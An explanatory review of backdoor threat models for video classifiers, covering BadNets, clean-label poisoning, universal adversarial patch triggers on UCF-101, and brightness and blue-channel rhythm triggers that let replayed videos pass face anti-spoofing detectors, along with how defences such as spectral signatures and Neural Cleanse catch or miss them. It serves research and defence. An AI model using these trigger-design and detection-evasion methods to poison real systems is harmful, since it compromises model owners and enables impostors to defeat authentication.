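# Backdoor threat models for video: what the attacker can do, how triggers are hidden, and what video adds to the image case

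## The threat model inherited from image classification (2017 to 2019)

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns during training. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but it gives the output the attacker wants when an input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, an object or an event of the attacker's choosing. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. Older poisoning attacks mostly tried to make a model less accurate, which its owner could notice by measuring accuracy. A backdoor is harder to notice this way because it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs more or less unchanged.

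Video models can have backdoors too. The usual case is action recognition, where the model takes a short recording and outputs the name of the action in it. Judging how serious such an attack is requires a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and constraints, as well as what the victim does and checks. The first threat model for action recognition came almost unchanged from work on still images between 2017 and 2019.

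### A yellow square on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on a US collection of 8,612 images of stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images, put a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

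The averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square trigger and to 76.3% when the trigger was a small picture of a bomb. An owner who checked only the overall figure would probably have accepted the yellow-square detector, though the results for each class might have raised questions.

### The formal model and its two measures

*Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the image threat model before adapting it to video, and the same notation works for both. A classifier *f* takes an input *x*, a picture or a video, and returns a label *y*. The training set *D* consists of input-label pairs. The attacker supplies a trigger function *G*, which adds the trigger to an input, and a label-shifting rule *S*, which sets the altered sample's label. Usually *S* sends every label to a single target class *t*, but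 in one of the digit experiments in *BadNets*, *S* turned each digit into the next, so that a marked 3 should be classified as a 4. The network gave the shifted label for more than 99% of marked digits.

The attacker divides *D* into a clean subset, D_clean, and a poisoned subset, D_poison. In the poisoned subset *G* alters the inputs and *S* alters the labels. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole:

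α = |D_poison| / |D|

The model then trains on both subsets together, using the ordinary classification loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. Because the trigger predicts the label, the model learns it like any other useful feature, without a special training step.

The attacker wants *f*(*x*) = *y* on inputs without the trigger and *f*(*G*(*x*)) = *t* on inputs with it. Clean accuracy measures the first goal, and the attack success rate measures the second. To compute the attack success rate, Hammoud and colleagues add the trigger to the test inputs that do not belong to the target class and count the share that the model assigns to that class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, gives a formula that counts all test inputs, including those already in the target class. On a balanced test set of ten classes, a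 perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% by the survey's formula, because a tenth of the inputs belong to the target class. With 101 classes, it would score about 1%.

### Two kinds of access

In *BadNets*, the attacker is an outsourced trainer. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so the victim hands the job to a service. The victim sends the training data and a description of the network (the number of layers, their sizes and the functions between them), and the trainer returns the weights. The trainer may add samples, change labels, alter the settings of the learning algorithm or even set weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture. The attacker therefore can't add a second network that checks for the trigger and overrides the first, so the weights of the victim's own network have to handle both normal classification and the backdoor. In the digit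 experiments they apparently did, since some filters in the first layer seemed to serve only to detect the trigger.

The victim does not fully trust the trainer, so they keep a validation set that the trainer cannot access and accept the returned model only if its accuracy on that set reaches a target. The target may come from a service contract, from knowledge of the task, or from a simpler model that the victim trained in-house. Because the validation set contains no triggers, this test can only catch an attack that lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues tested the attack on all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor, and they failed to output the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.09% of digits carrying the trigger.

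An outsourced trainer therefore has to hide how the model behaves, but the poisoned samples can be crude because the victim never receives them. A victim who downloads a finished model from a public repository is in much the same position, and some retraining may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, and got 74.9% accuracy without the trigger and 61.6% with it. Abbasi and colleagues add attackers who tamper directly with the weights of a released model, which also leaves the victim with no poisoned data to examine.

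The data-only attacker can alter some of the training data and does not run the training. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, name malicious data curators and crowdsourcing workers as candidates, along with any compromised source of data. Papers disagree about how much this attacker knows. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, grant access to the training data and knowledge of both the architecture and the training algorithm. At the other end, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the victim's training set. Such an attacker still reached a success rate above 90% on a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000. The trigger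 was a pair of glasses. (The faces were frames from YouTube videos, but the network took each frame as a separate picture.)

A data-only attacker has more to hide, because the victim holds the poisoned samples and can inspect them. Chen, Liu and colleagues used blending, which makes each altered image a weighted average of the original and the trigger pattern. They gave the pattern a small weight in the training samples to keep them inconspicuous, and a larger weight at test time, when inputs may not be inspected, to make the trigger more effective. The data-only attacker also cannot control how the victim crops, flips or otherwise processes the data before training.

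### Poisoned labels and clean labels

*BadNets* is a poisoned-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to samples from other classes and changes their labels to the target class. Anyone who inspects the data can see the wrong labels, and Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that checking a few hundred images can be enough to expose the attack. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. They then trained a modest classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the poisoned training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, several of them plainly mislabelled.

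A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only samples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Stamping the trigger on these samples is not enough by itself. Stamping it on 75 mislabelled pictures (0.15% of the training set) produced a very effective attack, but stamping it on 1,250 correctly labelled pictures, a quarter of the target class, pushed the success rate above 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

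A model can learn to classify a correctly labelled picture without using the trigger. If a picture of a bird is labelled "bird", the wings and beak are enough to give the right answer. The loss on that picture soon becomes low, and because training adjusts the weights mainly in response to samples with high loss, it does little to tie the trigger to the label. When the label is poisoned, the picture's content points to a different class, and only the trigger predicts the label.

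Turner and colleagues therefore made the real content harder for the model to use. One method uses a generative adversarial network, a model that produces pictures from points in an abstract space. They located a target-class picture and a picture of another class in that space and generated a new picture a fifth of the way from the first to the second. The other method adds an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels computed to raise the loss of a separate, trained classifier. Both kinds of picture still looked correctly labelled to the researchers, who then added the trigger. With the perturbation method, 75 pictures gave a success rate above 50% for half of the target classes.

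Adversarial perturbations worked better than generated mixtures. Turner and colleagues suggest that because the mixtures are blurry, the model may learn to use the trigger only when a picture contains little other evidence, whereas test pictures are sharp and contain plenty. Perturbed pictures contain features of a wrong class, so the model must learn during training to follow the trigger despite them. The researchers also tracked the loss on poisoned pictures with the trigger removed. It stayed high throughout training, which fits the claim that the model relied on the trigger to classify those pictures. However, when they poisoned the entire target class, the model misclassified all clean pictures of that class, which an acceptance test would catch.

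Clean-label attacks remain harder for the attacker. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) summarizes the later literature as showing that they need higher poisoning rates and succeed less often. Poisoning rates can't always be compared directly, because clean-label papers often report them as a share of the target class rather than of the whole training set. In CIFAR-10, 6% of one class is 0.6% of the training set. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022), which needs only examples from the target class, altered 0.5% of that class, or 0.05% of the whole set.

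A side result from Turner and colleagues is directly relevant to video. Training pipelines often flip images at random and shift the crop slightly to add variety to the data. Left-right flips and two-pixel crops made a trigger in one corner essentially useless, but placing copies in all four corners restored the attack. The attacker had to know about this routine processing step to design around it, even though the victim was not defending against anything.

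### What stealth means for a picture

Stealth includes using labels that match the content and making the trigger hard for a person to see. Papers usually measure visibility with a metric instead of human viewers. The L2 norm measures the total size of the change (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences), and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the average squared change with the largest possible pixel value on a logarithmic scale, and a higher value means the image is closer to the original. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between their internal features.

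The same trigger can score low on one of these measures and high on another. Tran and colleagues used single-pixel triggers, such as one grey pixel in a picture of an aeroplane that could be mistaken for a bit of cloud. The average change over the picture is tiny, but the L∞ norm of the change can be very large.

A trigger may also have to survive automated checks, which depend on what the victim has. A victim who trained on outside data still has the poisoned samples and can look for them. Spectral signatures, a method from Tran and colleagues, finds the direction in which the network's internal features for a class vary most and removes the samples farthest out along it. Activation clustering, from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, splits the last hidden layer's activations for each class into two groups and tests whether either looks poisoned, for example because it is unusually small.

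A victim who received only a finished model needs other tools. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then trains the model further. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) searches, for each class, for the smallest change that would push all inputs into that class, and flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small change. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines inputs as they arrive. It blends each picture with a series of others and raises an alarm if the predicted class hardly varies.

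These defences all rely on regularities in the triggers of their time. STRIP works only if the trigger is effective on any image and remains so when that image is heavily blended with another. Spectral signatures require poisoned and clean samples to be separated in the network's features, which they mostly were not in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). In most of that paper's test pairs, the method found none of the 100 poisoned images, even though the poisoned class was known in advance. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering has similar trouble when the trigger is as small as one pixel.

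### How a video reaches a model

A video classifier rarely receives the whole video, whereas an image classifier normally receives the whole picture, perhaps resized or lightly cropped. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames, and the model receives only a fraction of them, picked by a rule called frame sampling. Hammoud and colleagues sample 32 frames per video. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, were the first to apply an image attack to action recognition, and found that it failed. They sample 64 frames for one model and keep every fifth frame for another. The pipeline then brings the frames to a fixed size, commonly by cropping; both models in that study take frames of 224 by 224 pixels. The network receives only the resulting stack of frames, called the clip.

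Networks combine the frames in different ways. I3D (Inflated 3D ConvNet) extends an image network's filters along the time axis, so that each filter covers a small block of pixels across several neighbouring frames. Motion therefore enters the computation from the earliest layers. A CNN+LSTM model runs an ordinary image network on each frame separately and passes the results, in order, to a second network, so the model compares frames only after the image network has processed them. At test time, the scores from several clips of the same video, with different crops, are commonly averaged into one answer.

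Most experiments on action recognition use UCF-101 and HMDB-51, two benchmarks of short videos with 101 and 51 action classes. Zhao and colleagues describe UCF-101 as sparse, with many classes and few examples in each, which leaves a clean-label attacker few videos to alter. Without a backdoor, their I3D model reached 91.5% accuracy on UCF-101 and 63.4% on HMDB-51, and their CNN+LSTM model reached 76.6% and 45.3%. The acceptance test is a little weaker still at such accuracies, because a victim who expects about 63% from a clean model has no strong reason to reject one that scores 62%.

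### What the image model takes for granted

Video is sampled and cropped before it reaches the model, so a trigger in one frame or one corner may be lost, whereas a still image loses only a few pixels at the edge. The attacker may not know how the sampling and cropping are done. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data-only attacker knows the architecture and the training data but nothing else about the victim's training configuration, which would naturally include the choice of frames. An outsourced trainer chooses the frames during training, but the victim may choose them differently when using the model.

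A reviewer can inspect an image classifier's complete input by looking at one picture, whereas a single frame is only 1/32 of a 32-frame clip. PSNR and SSIM computed frame by frame do not measure differences between frames, so they could miss a pattern that is too faint to see in any still but flickers when the video plays, or a trigger that consists of a change over time.

The image threat model also assumes that pixels are the only input. A video usually has a soundtrack, and some recognition systems feed it to the model along with the frames. Others compute optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves between frames, and give that to a second network. When a system uses sound, an attacker can put the trigger in the soundtrack and leave every frame untouched, so a reviewer who checks only the frames will miss it.

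## The first test on action recognition: copied image triggers fail (2020)

In 2020 Zhao and colleagues applied Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, which was designed for small images, to action recognition. On UCF-101 it succeeded 1.1% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among 101 classes. They then designed a different trigger, which succeeded 82.2% of the time on the same benchmark. Hammoud and colleagues later wrote that the first result had stunted research on video backdoors. The experiments show that one image attack failed when copied to video, not that image attacks fail on video in general.

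### An attacker with a copy of the model

The study assumes a data-only attacker who has the training data and knows the network's architecture, but nothing else about how the victim trains. Every altered video keeps its correct label. Turner and colleagues assumed a slightly better-informed attacker, who also knew the training procedure.

The attacker uses this knowledge to train their own clean model as a stand-in for the victim's, then uses the stand-in to work out what to put into the poisoned videos. In the experiments, the stand-ins were the same clean I3D and CNN+LSTM models whose accuracy Zhao and colleagues report as the baseline. These stand-ins presumably sampled frames exactly as the victim's model did, but a real attacker would have to guess the victim's sampling method.

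To copy the image attack, Zhao and colleagues first added an adversarial perturbation to some of the target-class videos, to make the real action harder to recognise, and then stamped one fixed pattern on the frames. The copy may not be exact, because Turner and colleagues computed their perturbations on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, while the video models were apparently ordinary. Turner and colleagues used resistant networks because large perturbations computed on them tend to look like features of another class. Nobody checked whether this difference made the copied attack weaker.

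### Four conditions and five datasets

Zhao and colleagues named four "strict conditions" under which they expected image attacks to fail:

- The input has more dimensions, as video does because it adds time.
- The frames have high resolution, 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32.
- The dataset is "sparse", with many classes and few examples of each.
- The attacker has to leave the labels correct.

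To vary the first three, they ran the copied attack on five datasets, each time altering 30% of the target class with a trigger that covered about 1% of the picture. CIFAR-100 is the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. VOC2012-10 and UCF-10 each contain ten random classes, drawn from the photograph collection VOC2012 and from UCF-101 respectively. They used ResNet50, a standard image network, for the image datasets and I3D for the videos.

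The success rates and conditions below come from the paper by Zhao and colleagues. The numbers of altered samples are estimates based on class sizes.

| Dataset | Many classes | High resolution | Video | Altered samples | Share of whole training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | no | no | 1,500 | 3% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | no | no | 150 | 0.3% | 43.7% |
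| VOC2012-10 | no | yes | no | about 120 | about 3% | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | no | no | yes | about 30 | about 3% | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | yes | yes | yes | about 30 | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The two CIFAR datasets give the cleanest comparison because picture size and network stay the same. The attack's success rate falls from 78.2% to 43.7% as the number of classes rises from 10 to 100. But CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures per class, so the number of altered pictures also falls, from 1,500 to 150, and their share of the training set falls from 3% to 0.3%. We can't tell from this comparison which of these changes lowers the success rate.

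The drop from 47.2% on UCF-10 to 1.1% on UCF-101 involves two conditions at once, because Zhao and colleagues count UCF-10 as low-resolution. The network and the kind of video stay the same, and the number of altered videos stays roughly the same. But the frames get larger, the number of classes rises from 10 to 101, and the poisoned share of the training set falls from about 3% to 0.3%. The target class may also differ, since it is the first in alphabetical order in each dataset, but this hardly matters because the copied attack never passed 3.8% on any of the ten UCF-101 targets that Zhao and colleagues tried.

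The effect of resolution is harder to judge. Success falls by 53 points from CIFAR-10 to VOC2012-10, but the pictures are larger and the number of altered pictures is also more than 90% lower. The table lists VOC2012-10 as not sparse because it has only ten classes, while in a later experiment Zhao and colleagues call the full VOC2012 sparse, with 20 classes and around 400 images in each. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) provides some independent support for the resolution condition, as it also found that earlier clean-label attacks fail on high-resolution still images.

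The relevant comparison for video is between CIFAR-10 (images) and UCF-10 (videos), which both have ten classes and low resolution. The attack's success rate falls from 78.2% on CIFAR-10 to 47.2% on UCF-10. The time dimension may well make the attack harder, but the number of altered samples also falls, from 1,500 to about 30, and the network and subject matter change too. Video does not stand out as the largest obstacle, because this 31-point drop is smaller than the drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (about 35 points) or to VOC2012-10 (53 points), even though UCF-10 had the fewest altered samples of the four datasets.

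All five attacks use clean labels, so the fourth condition never varies. Later work suggests this condition matters a great deal. Copied image triggers succeeded on UCF-101 when Hammoud and colleagues changed the labels and let the attacker do the training. *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with clean labels for models that recognise actions from the positions of a person's joints. With changed labels and 5% of the training set poisoned, a nodding trigger reached 98.55% success. Clean-label attacks struggled to reach high success rates even though they altered 30% to 90% of the target class.

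One reason the skeleton study gives is that a clean-label attacker can only alter samples from the target class, which limits how many can be poisoned. In UCF-101 the limit is about 100 training videos, or 1% of the set, so a 5% poisoning rate is impossible.

### A patch that resembles the target class

To make the attack work, Zhao and colleagues replaced the arbitrary pattern with a small square that already pushes a clean model toward the target class, so the victim's model has less to learn.

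The attacker starts with random pixels in the bottom right corner of the clip. They paste this square onto videos from all the other classes, check how far the stand-in model's answer is from the target class, and adjust the pixels to bring it closer. The same square passes from video to video, so it ends up pushing videos of every kind in one direction. If *x* is a video, *t* the pattern and *m* a mask that equals 1 inside the square and 0 outside it, the altered video is

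x̃ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

and the attacker looks for the *t* that makes −log *p*(target | x̃) as small as possible on average, where *p* is the probability that the clean stand-in gives to the target class. Zhao and colleagues call the result a universal adversarial trigger. It is universal in that one pattern serves for all videos. The square stays in the same corner, but its pixels differ from frame to frame, which makes it a dynamic trigger.

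The second part of the remedy weakens the real content of the videos that the attacker will poison. As in the image attack, the attacker adds a perturbation that changes each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Zhao and colleagues tried two versions. The "uniform" one pushes the stand-in's output towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that the video no longer looks strongly like any action. The "targeted" one lowers the probability of the correct class until the stand-in classifies the video as some other action, often with high confidence. Despite its name, this version does not let the attacker choose the other action. The attacker then adds the square on top of the perturbed video. At test time the attacker adds only the square.

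With a 20 by 20 pixel square and 30% of the target class altered, this attack succeeded 82.2% of the time when the target was "apply eye makeup". Across ten target classes, its success rate ranged from 70.2% for horse racing to 91.3% for playing the dhol, a drum. The copied attack's success rate ranged from 0.0% to 3.8% on the same ten classes.

Zhao and colleagues also report no obvious decline in clean accuracy. This is less reassuring than it would be on CIFAR-10, because one class out of 101 contributes only about one percentage point to overall accuracy. A model could lose most of its ability to recognise the target action with little change in that figure.

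To find out which part of the remedy mattered, they combined three triggers with the two perturbations and with none:

| Trigger | UCF-101: none / targeted / uniform | HMDB-51: none / targeted / uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.4% / 0.0% |
| Random pattern, different in each frame | 2.2% / 0.0% / 1.7% | 0.0% / 4.1% / 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial trigger | 61.1% / 82.2% / 76.9% | 69.2% / 81.0% / 81.7% |

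The optimised square does most of the work. The perturbations add between 12 and 21 points to it, but they cannot rescue a pattern that means nothing to the model, and changing such a pattern from frame to frame does not rescue it either. (The fixed pattern with the targeted perturbation appears to be the same attack that scored 1.1% in the comparison of datasets. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the gap, though both scores are failures.)

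The attacker built the square to fool a clean model, so it might to some extent fool the victim's model even without any poisoned training videos. Part of the 82.2% could therefore come from an ordinary adversarial attack at test time rather than from the backdoor. The poisoning evidently contributes, because success rises at first as the attacker poisons more videos. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss how the square performs on an unpoisoned model, which would separate the two effects.

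Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to still images, using five target classes of VOC2012 and a 30 by 30 square, and it again beat the copied attack. A method that only fixed a video-specific problem would not be expected to help on photographs, so this result fits the reading that scarce examples and large frames were at least part of the obstacle in the first comparison.

### Patch size and the number of poisoned videos

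A larger square works better. Against I3D on UCF-101, the attack's success rate was 61.2% with a 16 by 16 square and 93.7% with a 28 by 28 square, while the copied attack's rate stayed very low even at 32 by 32. The paper gives the area of the 16 by 16 square as 0.005% of the image, but the correct figure is about 0.5% (256 of 50,176 pixels). The 28 by 28 square covers about 1.6%. The square replaces the pixels beneath it and is visible to anyone who looks at that corner of the video, so the attack relies on its labels to stay inconspicuous.

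The same slip probably affects another result in the paper, a success rate of 68.1% with 0.001% of the dataset poisoned. UCF-101 has roughly 10,000 training videos, so 0.001% would be a tenth of one video. If 0.001 is a fraction rather than a percentage, it means 0.1%, or about ten videos.

Success stayed above 60% when the attacker altered between 20% and 70% of the target class, fell steeply outside that range, and came close to zero when they altered the whole class. (Ten videos would be about a tenth of the class, so the 68.1% is hard to reconcile with a steep fall below 20%, even after the correction.) Zhao and colleagues suspect that the square works because it resembles the features a clean model learns for the class. If almost no clean videos remained, the victim's model would never learn those features and would pick up something more conspicuous instead.

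At 100% poisoning, the image attack had the opposite effect and produced a model that relied completely on the trigger. In video, the "something more conspicuous" may be the adversarial perturbation. At 100% poisoning, it appears in every training video of the target class and in no others, so a model could learn to recognise it and ignore the square. Test videos carry the square without the perturbation, so such a model would fail to assign them to the target class. This is a guess, which could be tested by a run at 100% poisoning with the square alone.

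### Optical flow as an obstacle

Zhao and colleagues also tested a two-stream system, in which one network receives the colour frames (RGB) and another receives the optical flow. They pasted the 20 by 20 square into the colour frames, computed the flow from the altered videos, and averaged the outputs of the two networks. They used the UCF-101 dataset and the I3D model, and poisoned 70% of the target class.

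The attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on the RGB network, 15.2% on the flow network and 54.7% on the two combined. The attacker had tuned the square's pixel values to an RGB model, but a flow network receives estimates of how points move instead of pixel values. The movement the flow algorithm finds in the square has little to do with what the attacker optimised.

The victim adds the flow stream to improve accuracy, so this protection requires nothing extra, but it is partial. The combined system still gave the attacker's answer more than half the time, presumably because a strong RGB prediction can outweigh a weak flow prediction when the system averages the two. The attacker also did not design a trigger for flow, so the 15.2% applies to an attacker who did not expect the second stream. The 68.5% is not comparable with the earlier 82.2% because this test used 70% poisoning instead of 30%.

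### What the defences caught

With data augmentation (random sampling, cropping or rotating of frames), success fell from 82.2% to 56.3%. The main experiments therefore seem to have run without augmentation. If so, random cropping can't be why the copied attack failed, and 56.3% is probably closer to what an attacker could expect from a normal training run. Zhao and colleagues write that the attacker can compensate by poisoning more videos, but they give no figures for this, and they report that success drops once more than 70% of the class is poisoned. Later studies examined separately how sampling and cropping affect triggers in general.

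Spectral signatures did much better. The target class had 101 training videos, 30 of them poisoned. The method removed 30 videos, of which 28 were poisoned. When Zhao and colleagues used only the square, without the perturbation, it caught 29 poisoned videos. With only the perturbation, it caught 12, not far above the nine or so that removing 30 videos at random would catch. The square makes the attack easier to detect because it moves the poisoned videos a long way in the model's internal features, and this defence looks for that shift. The same shift makes the square effective as a trigger. By contrast, the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* mostly escaped this method.

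A real victim would do somewhat worse than 28 out of 30. Tran and colleagues' method needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and it removes one and a half times that number from every class because the victim does not know which class is the target. In this test, the number removed happened to equal the number poisoned. Removing 30 videos from each class of UCF-101 would discard nearly a third of the training set.

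Zhao and colleagues answer that their attack still succeeds more than 40% of the time with less than 1% of the data poisoned. Almost any clean-label attack on UCF-101 would poison less than 1% of the data, because the entire target class is only about 1% of it. After the defence, two of the 71 videos left in the class were poisoned, or under 3%. They do not report retraining a model on the remaining videos, so the study has no direct evidence that the attack survives the defence.

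Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor. It reconstructs the smallest possible trigger pattern for each class and looks for an unusually small one. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the score as the distance between the smallest pattern's size and the median size, divided by the typical distance from the median, with a constant to put the result on a standard scale. A score above 2 means the model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but the poisoned I3D model scored below 2.

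Zhao and colleagues argue that the target class does not stand out because the patterns Neural Cleanse finds affect the model's internal features in much the same way as their trigger. This is plausible because the attacker made the square by almost the same search, on a clean model. Clean classes can have such patterns too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse could reconstruct a near-perfect "trigger" for a class nobody had poisoned, and in CIFAR-10 the pattern it recovered for one class looked like an aeroplane.

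Another possible explanation is that the search got stuck before it found the best pattern. *Pick your Poison* notes that this sometimes happens even with the simple image patches the defence was meant for. The search is much larger on video, where a 64-frame clip has 9.6 million values to adjust, compared with about 150,000 for a single 224-by-224 colour image. Hammoud and colleagues describe the video version as computationally demanding and hard to solve. Zhao and colleagues tested one configuration, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the trigger was well disguised or the search failed.

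### Whether the attacker could have the training data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, object that the study "impractically" assumes the attacker has access to the clean training set. The attack does depend on this access, because without the data the attacker has no close stand-in on which to optimise the square.

The objection is weak for models trained on public datasets. Anyone can download the 13,320 clips of UCF-101 and train a standard network on them. Turner and colleagues had already defended the same assumption for images, arguing that most systems use standard architectures and that public datasets exist for most kinds of input. But a public dataset makes it harder to get the altered videos into the victim's copy. The attacker would need, for example, to run a mirror that the victim downloads from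 or publish a modified version of the dataset, and a careful victim could compare the files with the original release.

Li and colleagues' own attacker is not obviously more realistic than Zhao and colleagues'. This attacker works without knowing the victim's architecture, so the threat model assumes less knowledge. But the attacker also has access to the training set, changes labels, and in the main experiments alters 20% of the training samples in each class, compared with 0.3% of the whole set for Zhao and colleagues.

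The objection is stronger for private data. Someone who contributes clips to a security company's training set may be able to alter those clips without seeing the rest. Some evidence from images suggests that such an attacker could still succeed. When Turner and colleagues computed their perturbations on a different architecture, trained on another dataset with the same ten classes, the attack was weaker but still worked. Abbasi and colleagues describe later clean-label attacks that need only limited knowledge of representative examples from the target class. These results don't carry over directly to the universal adversarial trigger, which the attacker fits to one model trained on one dataset. Zhao and colleagues always gave the attacker the right model and data, so their results don't show how much of the 82.2% would remain if the attacker used a substitute model trained on other videos.

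## Triggers made of change over time, in face authentication (2019 to 2022)

Zhao and colleagues put their trigger in one corner of the frame, where a crop can remove it. A trigger can also be a change in the whole picture from one frame to the next, so that it has no single location. Researchers first tried this on face authentication, where the attack has an obvious use.

An impostor may try to fool a face authentication system by holding up a phone that plays a video of an enrolled user, which is called a rebroadcast attack. To prevent this, the system runs two networks in sequence. The first, a rebroadcast detector, uses cues such as blinking, head movement and changes of expression to classify the video as live or replayed, and blocks replays. The second, a face recogniser, identifies the person in the videos that pass.

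The attacker plants the backdoor in the detector so that it classifies a replayed video as "live", the target class, when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered replays that the detector classifies as live. Because there are only two classes, the target class makes up a large part of the training set, so a clean-label attacker can poison a far larger share of the set than the 1% available in UCF-101.

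### The luminance trigger and its date

Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019), in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, multiplied every pixel of a frame by the same factor and varied that factor over time as a sine wave, so the video's average brightness rose and fell at a fixed rhythm. They took the idea from video watermarking, which had used average brightness to carry a hidden mark.

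An impostor's phone may be tilted, or held closer to the camera or farther away. Rotating, zooming or shearing a picture moves its pixels around, but each pixel has been scaled by the same factor, so the rhythm stays as it was. In simulations, rotations of up to 15 degrees and zooms between 80% and 120% left the success rate unaffected. Gamma correction, a non-linear change of contrast, lowered it marginally, and white balancing raised it marginally because it stretched the signal. (Whether a trigger survives a real screen and camera is a separate question.)

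When the attacker could change labels, the attack worked well with as little as 3% of the replayed training videos poisoned and labelled "live", provided the brightness change was stronger at test time than in training. Higher frequencies generally worked better. In one series of runs with 20% poisoned, every frequency from four cycles per second upwards reached 100% success.

With correct labels, the attacker had to alter at least 20% of the live videos to have any effect, and half of them to get more than 50% of replays past the detector. As with Turner and colleagues' images, the detector can classify a correctly labelled video by its real content and ignore the trigger. Raising the trigger's frequency or strength no longer helped reliably. Some of the attack's modest success may not come from the backdoor, because a strong enough brightness change also made a clean detector misclassify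 some replays.

The luminance attack by Bhalerao and colleagues came about half a year before the March 2020 paper that Zhao and colleagues call, to the best of their knowledge, "the first work on video backdoor attacks". The luminance manuscript is dated 28 August 2019, and Bhalerao and colleagues last updated the slides for their workshop talk on 25 September 2019. They also claimed to be first on video, with the qualification that earlier attacks on driving systems had ignored the time dimension. Zhao and colleagues can still claim the first attack on action recognition and the first clean-label attack on video with a high success rate. Bhalerao and colleagues had tested only a two-class detector, and wrote that a problem with more classes would show whether their method generalised.

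### An attacker who supplies the data

In *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) aimed to make a rhythmic trigger work without changing labels. Tondi and Barni had also worked on the luminance attack.

In this threat model, the victim chooses the network and training algorithm and runs the training, but outsources data collection to a third party. The victim does not fully trust this supplier, so they inspect the data and remove unsuitable or mislabelled videos before training. The attacker may alter only some of the live videos, and only during collection. Because of the inspection, the attacker cannot change labels or use a trigger that a reviewer could see.

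The trigger must also leave the face recogniser's decision unchanged. If it alters the face so much that the recogniser rejects it or identifies it as someone else's, the impostor fails even if the replay passes the detector. In action recognition, the attacker had only one model to fool and no second model to leave unaffected.

Guo and colleagues checked this with a recogniser trained on 50 people. It identified every face correctly, with and without the trigger, at all four strengths tested. The test was easy because the training and test images were frames from the same two videos of each person. Those videos were also live recordings with the trigger added, whereas the attack needs the recogniser to accept a face in a replay.

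### One cycle of the chrominance trigger

The new trigger changes only the blue part of the picture. Each pixel of a colour video has a red, a green and a blue value. In frame *j*, the attacker leaves red and green alone and multiplies every blue value by

(1 − Δ) + Δ · cos(2π(*j* − 1)/*T*)

Here Δ is the strength, between 0 and 1, and *T* is the length of one cycle in frames. The poisoned training videos used Δ = 0.07 and *T* = 2. In frame 1 the cosine is 1, so the factor is 0.93 + 0.07 = 1 and nothing changes. In frame 2 the cosine is −1, so the factor is 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86. The factor keeps alternating between these two values, so a constant blue value of 200 becomes 200, 172, 200, 172 and so on.

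With *T* = 8 the same strength gives a smoother wave:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Blue value of 200 | 200 | 196 | 186 | 176 | 172 | 176 | 186 | 196 |

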